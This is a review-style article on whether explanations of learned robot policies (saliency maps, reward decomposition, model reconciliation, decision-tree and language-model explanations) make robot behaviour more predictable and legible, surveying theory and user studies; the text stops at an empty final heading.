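# Do Explanations of a Robot's Decisions Make Its Learned Behaviour More Predictable and Legible?

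## What it means to predict, read and explain a robot

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of artificial intelligence that tries to make machines that learn by trial and error understandable to the people who build, use or stand near them. In robotics, it overlaps with older research on how a robot should move so that onlookers can tell what it is about to do. Both start from the same practical problem, which is that people who can't anticipate a robot get in its way or avoid it unnecessarily. Many robots in shared assembly work stop whenever a person enters their workspace, and workers who can predict the robot's moves cause fewer of these stops, as Narayan notes in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025).

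Explaining a robot's decisions is the obvious way to try to make its learned behaviour more predictable and legible. Whether it works is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on what each researcher meant by "predict" and "understand", and on whether anyone tested if the explanations helped.

### Policies, rewards and learning

A policy is a rule that maps each situation a robot can be in to an action. An engineer can write the policy by hand, or write only a reward function and leave the robot to find a policy. The reward function scores each step the robot takes, and the robot looks for a policy that gets the highest total score.

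*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses a delivery robot on a small grid as its example. The robot loses one point for every move and three more for driving through mud, and its best policy is to take the route with the highest score. Suppose the straight route takes four moves and its first square is muddy. That route scores −7, while a dry route with two extra moves scores −6, so the best policy goes round the mud. Now add a second patch, so that the shortest dry route needs four extra moves. Going round scores −8, so the best policy takes the straight route through the mud, which still scores −7. Someone who saw only the first trip and concluded that the robot avoids mud would predict the second trip wrongly.

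Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error procedure by which a robot finds such a policy. In one common version, Q-learning, the robot keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update after each step as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

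Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the "max" term is the estimate for the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1 and all estimates start at zero. The first time the robot drives into the mud, it loses four points, and its estimate for "straight on" drops to −2. The first step of the dry detour loses one point, so that estimate drops to −0.5. The detour already looks better, but this is premature because its estimate does not yet include the extra moves further along. Over many trips, the "max" term brings the later losses into the earlier estimates, which settle at −7 for "straight on" and −6 for the detour. The finished policy picks the action with the higher estimate.

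With a hand-written policy, a curious person can ask for the rule and read it. The designer of the delivery robot has no such rule to hand over, only the scores that went in and a table of estimates that came out. On a realistic robot even the table is gone, because the number of possible situations is too large and a neural network stands in for it. The rewards also interact. Lee and colleagues' full example has a charging square worth 3.5 points, so a detour of three extra moves now pays if it passes the charger, and a person has to weigh three numbers against the layout of each new grid. (The contrast is one of degree. A long enough program is hard to foresee too.)

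A similar difficulty arises with robots that learn from human teachers. In the past, a robot arm recorded a person's demonstration and replayed it with slight changes. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, contrast this with an arm that sees someone insert one chair leg and must work out how to add the others. The teacher doesn't know whether the arm has learned to insert chair legs or will break them. Habibian and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. Watching the robot work closes only part of the gap, because each run shows only how the robot behaves in the situations that came up.

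### Predictability, legibility and expectability

Predictability is how well a person who knows a robot's goal and situation can say in advance what it will do. For example, suppose a robot arm is in front of two cups that are side by side. A person who knows that the arm is going to pick up the right-hand cup will expect it to reach straight for that cup, and the motion is predictable if it does.

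If the person doesn't know which cup the arm is reaching for, they have to infer it from the movement, and for the first half of a straight reach it could be either. If the arm swings wide to the right, they can tell early that it is reaching for the cup on the right. Legibility is how quickly and surely a person can infer a robot's goal from watching it act, so the wide swing is legible. It is also less predictable than the straight reach, because it looks a little odd to someone who already knows the goal.

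Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in the longer *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, trace the conflict to two opposite inferences, from a known goal to the action for predictability and from the action to an unknown goal for legibility. They compare this to handwriting. People make some effort to write legibly for a reader, but friends who open someone's diary expect the usual scrawl. The two properties coincide when only one goal could explain the movement, which is perhaps why earlier roboticists tended to assume that predictable motion would also be legible.

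Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer as someone who expects efficiency, so the most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost as the observer judges it, which need not be how the robot judges it. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) keep both definitions but point out that computational work often assumes a shared cost, while people's real expectations can seldom be written as an explicit formula. This matters a good deal for a learned policy. An onlooker who assumes the delivery robot wants the shortest route will mispredict its path at the first patch of mud, even if the robot is driving efficiently by its own measure. An explanation could correct that assumption without changing how the robot drives.

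A clear goal also doesn't guarantee predictable movement. It may be obvious that a robot arm is bringing someone a cup, but the arm may still jerk or change course on the way. Pagliarani and colleagues list this as one of the failures.

Expectability is a person's judgement, made after the robot acts, of how far it did what they had expected. For example, once the arm has lifted the right-hand cup, the person says whether they expected it to. Expectability differs from predictability because a person who made no forecast can still find the outcome natural in hindsight.

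Researchers do not use these words consistently, least of all "legibility". Dragan and Srinivasa mention an earlier study that counted motion as legible only if it both revealed the goal and matched expectation. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, call the concept somewhat vague and find several incompatible ways of measuring it. Some researchers asked people to predict a robot's future behaviour from its past behaviour, some measured how well people did an unrelated task while a robot drove around them, and some used questionnaires to ask how well people felt they understood its intentions. Others computed a number from the trajectory. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, use a questionnaire that defines legibility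 differently, as how far people understood why the robot moved as it did.

Knowing which cup a robot is reaching for is different from knowing why it chose that cup. A spoken explanation after the reach can raise people's ratings of how well they understand why the robot acted, without making the movement easier to read. So a finding that explanations improve legibility may not show that people can infer the robot's goal more easily from its motion.

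### Kinds of explanation

An explanation, for present purposes, is information given to a person about why the robot acts as it does. A local explanation covers one decision in one situation, and a global explanation covers the policy as a whole. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies and 90 that explain single actions, with only 13 on stretches of behaviour in between. These are the main forms, applied where possible to the mud:

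- A saliency map colours the parts of the robot's input image that most affected its choice. One way to make it is to blur small regions in turn and record how much the policy's output changes. The mud would probably light up, which tells the viewer that the mud mattered but not whether the robot steers towards it or away from it.
- Reward decomposition splits the expected reward by source. At the first patch it would set −4 for moves and −3 for mud on the straight route beside −6 for moves and nothing for mud on the way round.
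- A counterfactual statement says what the robot would have done had some fact been different: "If the way round had been two moves longer, the robot would have gone through the mud."
- A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the policy. Half of the 34 surrogate methods in Saulières's survey use a decision tree, a branching series of tests, which a program can put into words: "If there is mud ahead and a dry route costs at most two extra moves, go round." The person is reading the imitation, so the explanation is wrong wherever the tree and the policy differ.
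- Chosen demonstrations are example runs that someone, or an algorithm, picks because they are informative. Lee and colleagues' pair of trips works this way. The two-move detour implies that mud costs at least as much as two moves, and the drive through the mud implies that it costs no more than four. Viewers narrow down the reward for themselves, which may suit them better than a list of weights: Narayan reports that people find raw reward numbers overwhelming when the policy is complex.
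- A reasoning trace is the text that some robot models write about the scene and their plan before they act. The model that moves the robot also writes the text, but this alone doesn't make the text faithful, meaning that it reflects the process which produced the action.

Most of these methods are local. The surrogate tree and the chosen demonstrations are global, and they are most directly aimed at helping a person predict what the robot will do in new situations.

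### Ways of measuring success

To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers can ask people or test them. In a self-report, people rate their own understanding, confidence or trust, typically on a five- or seven-point scale. In a prediction test, they say what the robot will do in a given situation, and the researcher scores their answer against what the robot does.

Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that fall squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 ran a user study. Such studies usually rely on self-report, and *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues against using it alone. Ratings record what people think of an explanation. They may shift with the wording of a question and who answers it, and researchers often borrow rating scales without much grounding in survey design.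 Above all, an explanation is meant to let someone do something, such as find a fault or work alongside the machine, and a high rating doesn't establish that they can. Ratings therefore miss what Gyevnar and Towers call actionability, the ability of an explanation to change what people do.

They illustrate their alternatives with a small game world in which a learned policy controls a soldier who should protect farmers from skeletons.

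| Task for the participant | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action, or next several | Will the soldier go north, south, east or west, or attack? | People may guess correctly; one action reveals little about a long task |
| Pick the overall goal from a list | Protect the villager, only kill skeletons, or die as soon as possible? | Researchers must train a separate policy for each goal |
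| Pick the next sub-goal | Cross the nearest bridge or go to the skeletons' cave? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Say what change would alter the action | Move the villager, or remove a skeleton? | A counterfactual explanation may give the answer away |

The first task is closest to predictability as defined above, and the goal task has more in common with legibility. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take to answer, which is easy to measure but noisy. They also suggest recording the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way when people work with the machine.

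Each of these tests favours some kinds of explanation over others. Next-action prediction rules out any explanation that names the next action, though a bystander may need exactly that. A team can also score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers concede such points, and they would keep self-report alongside the tests, because a person who is confident and wrong may be worse off than one who never saw an explanation. They argue from worked examples and report no experiment of their own, but later data support their argument. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people's ratings of an AI system's explanations correlated only weakly, at .24 or less, with how accurately they predicted the system.

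A prediction test can also be too easy. In *ReShap* (2026), participants saw a situation from an Atari video game together with a readable version of the policy, and had to work out the action from it. This tests whether people can follow a rule they can see. They might still be unable to predict the action without it, as someone who meets a robot in a corridor usually has to.

The first of three questions to ask of every study is whether it included a group that saw no explanations. Gyevnar and Towers recommend such a group in any study, to show whether people are guessing at random or favouring certain answers. On the grid, a person who knows nothing about the rewards and always predicts the shortest path will be right whenever there is no mud or charger nearby, so those correct answers are not evidence that an explanation helped.

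A test of prediction should use situations people have not seen, because they can repeat a demonstrated route from memory. The person who decided that the robot never enters mud would predict its route correctly if shown the first grid again, but would get the second grid wrong. Narayan therefore tested people on robots in unfamiliar layouts, and showed mud as plain coloured squares so that people could not rely on their ordinary ideas about mud.

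It also matters whether the robot's policy was learned. An experimenter who writes the robot's behaviour by hand knows the true reason for each action and can therefore give a correct explanation. Such an experiment can show how people use good explanations, but not whether anyone can extract equally good ones from a trained network, whose behaviour may include patterns that its designers never intended and have not noticed.

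## Theory: when to explain a plan and when to change it

The most developed theory of when a robot should explain itself comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal as efficiently as possible. A planning robot is the easy case because it works from an explicit description of its task, which its explanations can draw on. A robot with a learned policy may have no such description, and several mathematical results limit what anyone can extract from the policy after training.

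### Two models of one task

A planning model lists the facts that can be true or false, the starting state, the goal, and the actions the robot can take. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects that hold afterwards. For example, driving from the hall to the storeroom might have a cost of 8 and require a clear corridor. The optimal plan is the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total cost.

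The person watching also has a model of the robot's task, H, which may be wrong. The robot's own model is R. A plan π has cost C(π, R) in the robot's model and C(π, H) in the person's, and the lowest possible costs in each are C\*(R) and C\*(H). A plan that the person believes is impossible has infinite cost in H. The robot surprises the person when C(π, H) is greater than C\*(H), that is, when they think a lower-cost plan was available. The delivery robot's detour round the mud can surprise someone in this way.

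Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, define two remedies. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own optimal plan π and gives the person a set of corrections E, chosen so that

C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

Here H + E is the person's model after the corrections. The robot only needs to correct enough mistakes to make its plan the best one in H + E, and the shortest E that does so is a minimally complete explanation. Alternatively, the robot can explain nothing and choose an explicable plan, which works in R and has a cost in H close to C\*(H), even if its cost in R is higher than necessary.

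Neither definition is quite the same as predictability. If two corridors are equally short, the person will find either choice reasonable but still not know which one the robot will take. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) therefore treats predictability as a separate property. A robot is more predictable the fewer ways of finishing the task the person still thinks possible once it has started. The book also defines "legibility" more broadly than usual, to cover anything about the robot's model that its actions reveal, not just its goal. The two remedies guarantee something closer to expectability, meaning that a person who sees the plan should find nothing wrong with it.

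The guarantee also assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot. Someone who knows every reward on the delivery robot's grid may still add up the rewards along a route wrongly. Correcting the person's beliefs wouldn't help, because they are already right. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats this as a different problem that needs different explanations, such as a worked comparison with the plan the person had in mind.

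### What an explanation costs

Explanations take up time and radio bandwidth, while conforming wastes the robot's effort. The 2017 paper puts both into one objective. The robot chooses π and E to minimise

|E| + w · [C(π, R) − C\*(R)]

provided that π works in R and is optimal in H + E. The first term counts the corrections, and the bracket is the extra cost that the robot bears to avoid making more of them. The weight w (α in the original) sets how many corrections a unit of extra cost is worth. At w = 0 wasted effort doesn't matter and the robot conforms as far as it can. At high values of w it keeps to its own best plan and explains.

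In this example with invented numbers, a robot has to reach a storeroom. The main corridor would take 16 minutes because the robot has to climb slowly over rubble, and a back route would take 10. The person thinks the corridor is clear and would take 8 minutes, so they expect the robot to go that way. The robot can do what the person expects and take 6 minutes longer than necessary, or it can take the back route and send one message saying that rubble blocks the corridor. The message raises the corridor time to 16 minutes in the person's model too, so the back route is then the best plan in both models.

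Let k be the penalty for the message. Conforming scores 6w and explaining scores k, so explaining has the lower score whenever k < 6w. With w = 1, the two scores are equal at k = 6. If each message counts as 1, as in the original objective, the robot should explain once w exceeds 1/6.

Explaining becomes more worthwhile when the trip is repeated, as long as the person remembers the message and the rubble stays put. A message that costs 20 is not worth sending for one trip, but conforming on four trips would cost 24 in total. However, a minimal correction for today's plan may make yesterday's plan look wrong again, and to prevent this the robot must reveal more at the outset.

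The robot could also take the back route and say nothing. The 2017 objective rules this out because the plan has to be optimal in the person's corrected model. But Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati later added a third term, a penalty p for leaving the person puzzled. If all the weights are 1, the totals to minimise are 16 for conforming, 10 + k for explaining and 10 + p for silence. Silence is then best when p is below both k and 6, as it might be for a passer-by who is in no danger of a collision.

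There are also intermediate plans. On the search-and-rescue maps that Chakraborti and colleagues used in 2017, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Balanced plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. With these averages in the objective, the fully explicable plan is best for w below about 0.13, the balanced plan is best from there to 0.5, and the optimal plan with full explanation is best above that. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

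Sometimes the robot can't conform without explaining something, because the plan the person expects is impossible. In one demonstration on these maps, even the most explicable route required the robot to report a blocked passage. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats messages as steps in the plan and allows ordinary steps to inform the onlooker too, so a robot can show a new skill instead of describing it. The method also turns the whole task into a single ordinary planning problem, whereas the earlier search had to solve a new one for every set of corrections it considered. On one bartending task, the earlier search's running time rose from 19 seconds with two differences between the models to 93 minutes with ten.

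### People judging explained plans

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the theory on people in a mock search-and-rescue task. In the scenario, a disaster has altered a building, so the robot inside has a newer map than the commander outside.

In the first experiment, people wrote the explanations by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that each of 12 plans would work and was the best available. Most marked every difference between the maps. Another ten had the same task but were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People can evidently explain plans the way the theory recommends, though they did so mainly when asked to be brief. Many in the first group also added comments in their own words, and they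 were more sure that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander on 12 maps. They saw the robot's route drawn on the old map and had to say whether it was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could also pass. The experimenters warned of a 400-point penalty for approving a plan that couldn't work, although they included no such plan.

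Most of the participants who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly, and most strongly agreed afterwards that their trust in the robot had grown. The correct judgements are weaker evidence for the explanations than they seem, because no group went without explanations. Also, the right answer after a complete explanation was always "optimal", so participants could have scored well by simply agreeing with the robot. But they also did well on maps where a deliberately incomplete explanation showed only that the plan would work.

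Participants asked for fewer explanations when the plan was explicable, but they still asked for one about a third of the time, partly because of the scoring. If an explanation makes the right answer certain, asking for one earns 45 points, and guessing is the better choice only for someone who is at least 93 per cent sure. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that people may fail to recognise the best route on their own map.

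Neither experiment tested prediction, because the commander saw the route before judging it. In a prediction test, people would have seen the corrections but not the route, and then drawn the route themselves, preferably for a new destination. The results support the claim that corrections help people evaluate a plan they can see, which is more useful to a supervisor who approves plans than to someone sharing a corridor with the robot.

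### When the robot has no model to share

The experimenters drew both maps, so they knew exactly what the robot and the commander believed. The theory likewise assumes that the robot knows H and has an explicit R in terms the person understands.

The first assumption is easier to relax. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati let the robot mark some of the person's beliefs as possible and then look for an explanation despite the uncertainty. But k uncertain beliefs give 2^k possible models of the person, so ten give 1,024.

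For learned policies the second assumption matters more. A neural network that turns camera images into movements contains no list of preconditions in English. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati describe a way to build one afterwards, with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as their example:

1. The user names some concepts, such as the character standing next to the skull, and supplies example screens with and without each.
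2. A classifier learns to recognise each concept.
3. The system tries each action in many simulated situations. It starts by assuming that every concept is a precondition, and strikes out any that was absent on an occasion when the action succeeded.
4. It records which concepts changed, and these are the action's effects.

When the user asks why the character didn't do something else, the system can name the precondition that the alternative would have violated. If it finds no such precondition and the alternative would have been no worse than what the character did, it infers that the user's list is missing a concept.

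This procedure requires a simulator and a patient user, and for complex tasks it describes only situations close to the plan. It also recovers facts about the game rather than about the network. The system may correctly report that walking into the skull is fatal, while the network jumped for another reason, perhaps because it always jumps at that spot. The explanation would then justify the action without being faithful, and it would mislead anyone who used it to predict what the network will do when the skull is gone.

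Recent work on physical robots still mostly avoids the problem. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that the robot has a database of objects and actions, a model of the current scene, and the preconditions and effects of each action. It also assumes that the robot's internal symbols already correspond to English words, so that a mug is stored as "green mug" rather than as an unlabelled object.

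### Limits on explaining a trained policy afterwards

A person might naturally ask a learning robot what it expected to happen. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that a conventionally trained agent does not in general retain the information needed to answer. A Q-learning agent stores only its estimates Q(s, a), or Q-values, and different futures can add up to the same value. On the delivery robot's grid, a value of −6 could stand for six dry moves or for three moves, one of them muddy.

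The proof uses a small example. An agent moves up or down twice, earning 2 if it makes the same choice both times and 1 if it switches. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, and there are two optimal policies. No person or program given only the starting position's value of 2 can tell which end the agent is heading for. The theorem applies wherever a task has more than one optimal policy.

Their remedy is to collect the missing information during training. Alongside each Q-value the agent keeps a "belief map" B(s, a), a table of how often it expects to visit each situation and take each action there. The update copies the Q-learning rule, with visits in place of rewards:

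B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ B(s′, a′) − B(s, a) ]

Here α is again the learning rate, 1(s, a) is a table with a one for the current situation and action and zeros elsewhere, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next situation. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value at every stage of training. The map would hold six ordinary moves at −1 each for the dry route, and two ordinary moves and one at −4 for the muddy route. Both routes still total −6, but the map shows which moves make up each total.

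Yau and colleagues tried this on blackjack, a cart that balances a pole, and a simulated taxi. In blackjack, the map of a poorly trained agent showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust. The maps match the Q-values exactly only for agents that store their values in a table. They don't match exactly for neural networks, which start from random weights, but those maps still looked informative. Yau and colleagues concede that the method best suits small problems that are easy to draw. They inspected the maps and checked the arithmetic, but did not test whether the maps help people predict what an agent will do.

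The theorem also applies only to what the agent expected. Anyone with a simulator can still run the finished policy and watch what it does. This can differ from what the agent expected, for instance if the robot now works in a different environment from the one it trained in. An engineer looking for a fault would want to know about that difference, but the simulated run probably predicts the robot's behaviour better, provided the simulator is accurate.

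A second limit concerns feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, asked whether someone who sees only these numbers can tell how a model would respond to a change in one input. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, among them the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

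- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output here and its average output on some baseline, such as an all-black image.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a robot sets its speed using only its distance from the nearest person. At the baseline distance of zero it stands still, and at one metre it moves at 0.5 metres per second. Completeness requires the attribution for distance at one metre to be 0.5, regardless of the robot's speed at other distances. One policy might speed up steadily as the distance grows. Another might reach 0.8 metres per second at 70 centimetres and be slowing down again by one metre. Both policies have the same attribution at one metre, but if the person takes a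 small step back from there, the first robot accelerates and the second brakes.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pair of behaviours. For any behaviour near the current input and any attribution, some model has both. Therefore, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better balance of correct and false alarms than random guessing. The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave one way nearby and vary freely further away, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

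This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on a particular trained network. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. They used the attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler methods, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the current input), sometimes did better on tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. None of these networks controlled a robot, but a policy that maps camera images to actions is the same kind of function.

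The gradient does describe the effects of extremely small changes, and attributions are reliable for simple linear models. Saliency maps made by blurring parts of an image need not be complete in the sense above, so the theorem doesn't show whether they work. Experiments with people are better evidence for that.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit that matters when a robot is retrained. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as a camera and a laser scanner might about the distance to a wall, equally good models can rely on either one. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every input in order. An owner who has learned that the camera matters most could find the order reversed after a software update, even if the robot drives the same way.

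Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. For the robot above, this means moving the simulated person back in small steps and recording the speed each time. The resulting counterfactual statement comes directly from the policy's behaviour, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it covers only the question someone chose to test.

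## Experiments that explain one decision at a time

The impossibility results above don't cover every kind of explanation or show how people use explanations. To study this use, researchers let people watch a simulated agent (a program that acts in a game or small artificial world), give them a local explanation, and ask them what the agent will do.

In some of these experiments, the explanation covers the decision that people have to predict, so they only need to interpret the explanation. In others, it covers an earlier decision, and people have to apply what they learned to a new situation, as someone who works near a robot would.

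### Saliency maps and reward bars

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to play Ms. Pacman, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Their saliency maps highlight whole objects instead of pixels. A program paints over one object at a time in the background colour and records how much the network's estimate for an action changes. On the delivery robot's grid, painting over the first patch of mud would raise the estimate for the straight route from −7 to −4, so the mud would score −3. The sign shows whether an object makes the action more or less attractive, which many saliency maps don't show.

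Forty people watched short clips that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw saliency maps for the same three frames. The group with maps predicted 58.0 per cent of the moves correctly and the group with screenshots 56.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The test was easy in one respect, because the last map covered the moment of the decision people had to predict.

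In another respect, the comparison was unfair to the maps, which left out the maze walls and did not identify the objects. Each group had information that the other lacked, and no group saw both. People also had trouble reading the maps. When asked whether a set of maps belonged to a clip they had just seen, they were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Iyer and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped.

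Results differed greatly between scenes, which the averages don't show. In one scene, Ms. Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some dots. Three quarters of the screenshot group predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. In the group with maps, 60 per cent predicted down, which was correct. The maps helped in one other scene, while the screenshot group did better in a third scene. With only ten scenes and 20 people per group, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but a test across all the scenes confirmed that the effect of the maps varied between them.

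The cherry scene suggests that a local explanation is most useful when the agent's goals differ from those a person would have in its place. It can't improve the predictions of people who would have guessed correctly without it.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations of an agent's earlier decisions help people predict later ones. The agent, a set of neural networks trained over 30,000 games, controls a tank that has to attack one of four objects on a map. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. The 124 participants had never studied computer science or taken a course in AI. For each of 14 decisions, they clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack before seeing what it did.

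One group saw no explanations, while the other three saw saliency maps, reward bars or both after each decision. Reward bars show a reward decomposition, which splits the reward for each target into six sources, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or a loss for damage to a town. The agent adds up the bars for each target and attacks the one with the highest total. The bars are therefore faithful, at least to how the agent compares its options, so if they fail to help, the cause must be something other than inaccuracy.

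After the last decision, participants described in their own words how the agent chose its targets, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw no explanations. The scoring centred on four principles that the designers wanted the agent to follow, such as attacking enemies rather than friends and preferring large, healthy targets. A high score therefore shows that a person understood the design. A trained network may depart from its design in some situations, and participants who noticed this would not necessarily have scored higher.

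The prediction results were less encouraging. In some situations, people who saw both kinds of explanation predicted the next attack less accurately than every other group, including the one that saw no explanations. They also reported disproportionate mental effort, which is not surprising given that each decision came with 28 bars (six and a total for each of four targets) and the system computed five saliency images for every bar. Their predictions may also have suffered because a good general description of the tank's behaviour doesn't show what it will do when its goals conflict. Someone who has learned that the tank favours large targets and tends to avoid destruction still can't tell whether it will attack a large fort for the points or a small one that does less damage in return.

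Reward bars are more helpful for the narrower question of which of two rewards an agent values more. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), they improved people's answers to this question in both a driving simulation and Pacman. Adding a video summary of the policy brought no overall gain. However, the bars display something close to the answer, and a person who knows the agent's preferences must still work out how it will act on a new map.

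### From a decision tree to a sentence

Language models later made it possible to explain a decision in ordinary sentences. A language model that sees only the situation and the action can easily make up a plausible reason, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, first give it information about the policy. Their method has three steps:

1. A program fits a decision tree to the agent's recorded actions. It then lets the tree act, looks up what the agent would have done in the situations the tree got into, and fits the tree again with these added.
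2. To explain an action, the program follows the tree from the top down to that action and lists the conditions it passes on the way.
3. A language model receives this list along with the action, a description of the world and some worked examples, and writes a short explanation.

They tried it in a simulated building of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues the victims who may be underneath. In one version, the two agents explore every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone. In another, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Both versions often make the same move, so only the next move shows which version is running.

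Zhang and colleagues checked 20 explanations of such ambiguous moves by agents that were exploring first. When the language model was given the tree path, it identified the strategy 90 per cent of the time. It never did so when given only a sample of situations and actions, or no information about the policy. In those cases, its explanations treated the agents as if they would clear and rescue at the first opportunity, much as the people who saw screenshots assumed that Ms. Pacman would go for the cherry.

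In a 2025 experiment with a later version of the method, 29 participants watched an animation of an agent in this building and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations came from four sources: the three-step method, a language model given only raw samples of situations and actions, a fixed template that turned the tree path into text, and a human expert.

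Correct predictions were significantly more likely with the three-step explanations than with no explanation, raw samples or the template. The researchers report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so someone who is right half the time has odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by 4 would make that person right 80 per cent of the time, and by 14, 93 per cent of the time.

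Unfortunately, the main text and the appendix of the published account match the same three odds ratios to different comparisons:

| Three-step explanation compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Explanation from raw samples | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Templated tree path | 18.1 | 4.0 |

The difference matters for deciding whether a poor explanation is worse than none. Going by the main text, both weaker kinds of explanation did harm. Dividing the ratios gives odds about 3.5 times lower with raw samples than with no explanation, and about 4.5 times lower with the template. Going by the appendix, raw samples were only slightly worse than no explanation, and the template made the odds about 3.5 times *higher*. These estimates are rough because each ratio comes from its own statistical model, and the researchers did not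 directly compare the weaker explanations with no explanation.

The appendix is probably right. Participants made a prediction without an explanation before every prediction with one, so the comparison with no explanation had the most data and should have the smallest standard error. The ratio of 14.2 has the smallest standard error of the three. The comparison with no explanation also has the smallest standard error in the appendix's other tests of prediction accuracy. If the appendix is right, the experiment gives no good reason to think that the templated path harmed anyone, and only weak evidence that the explanations from raw samples did.

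Participants always predicted without an explanation first, so some of the improvement could come from having a second try. This probably explains little of it, since the people who read explanations from raw samples also had a second try and did far worse. A bigger reservation is that the instructions told participants to base their prediction of the next move on the explanation. When an explanation names the room the engineer is heading for, the participant only has to find the way there on the map. As in *ReShap*, the result shows that people could use the explanation in front of them, not that they could predict the agent later without it.

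Participants did about as well with the three-step explanations as with the human expert's. Only 16 pairs of answers differed between the two, too few to establish that the explanations are equally good.

### Errors that readers did not notice

The language model sometimes invented facts in its explanations, such as a victim in a room that had none. The researchers asked participants to mark anything they thought was false, but the marks had no significant relation to the real errors.

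Real errors had no measurable effect on how accurately people predicted, either. That may be because a wrong detail does little harm when the explanation gets the destination right. But the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The margin of error for three-step explanations compared with none runs from about half the odds of a correct prediction to about double. Even if an invented victim doesn't make people worse at predicting the engineer's next move, it would matter a great deal to a rescue worker who went to look for that victim.

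People predicted far better with the three-step explanations than with those from raw samples, but they showed no significant preference for them. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, people who saw small cause-and-effect diagrams for single decisions gave an average rating of 4.00 to the statement that they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves.

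### Scripted agents and learned policies

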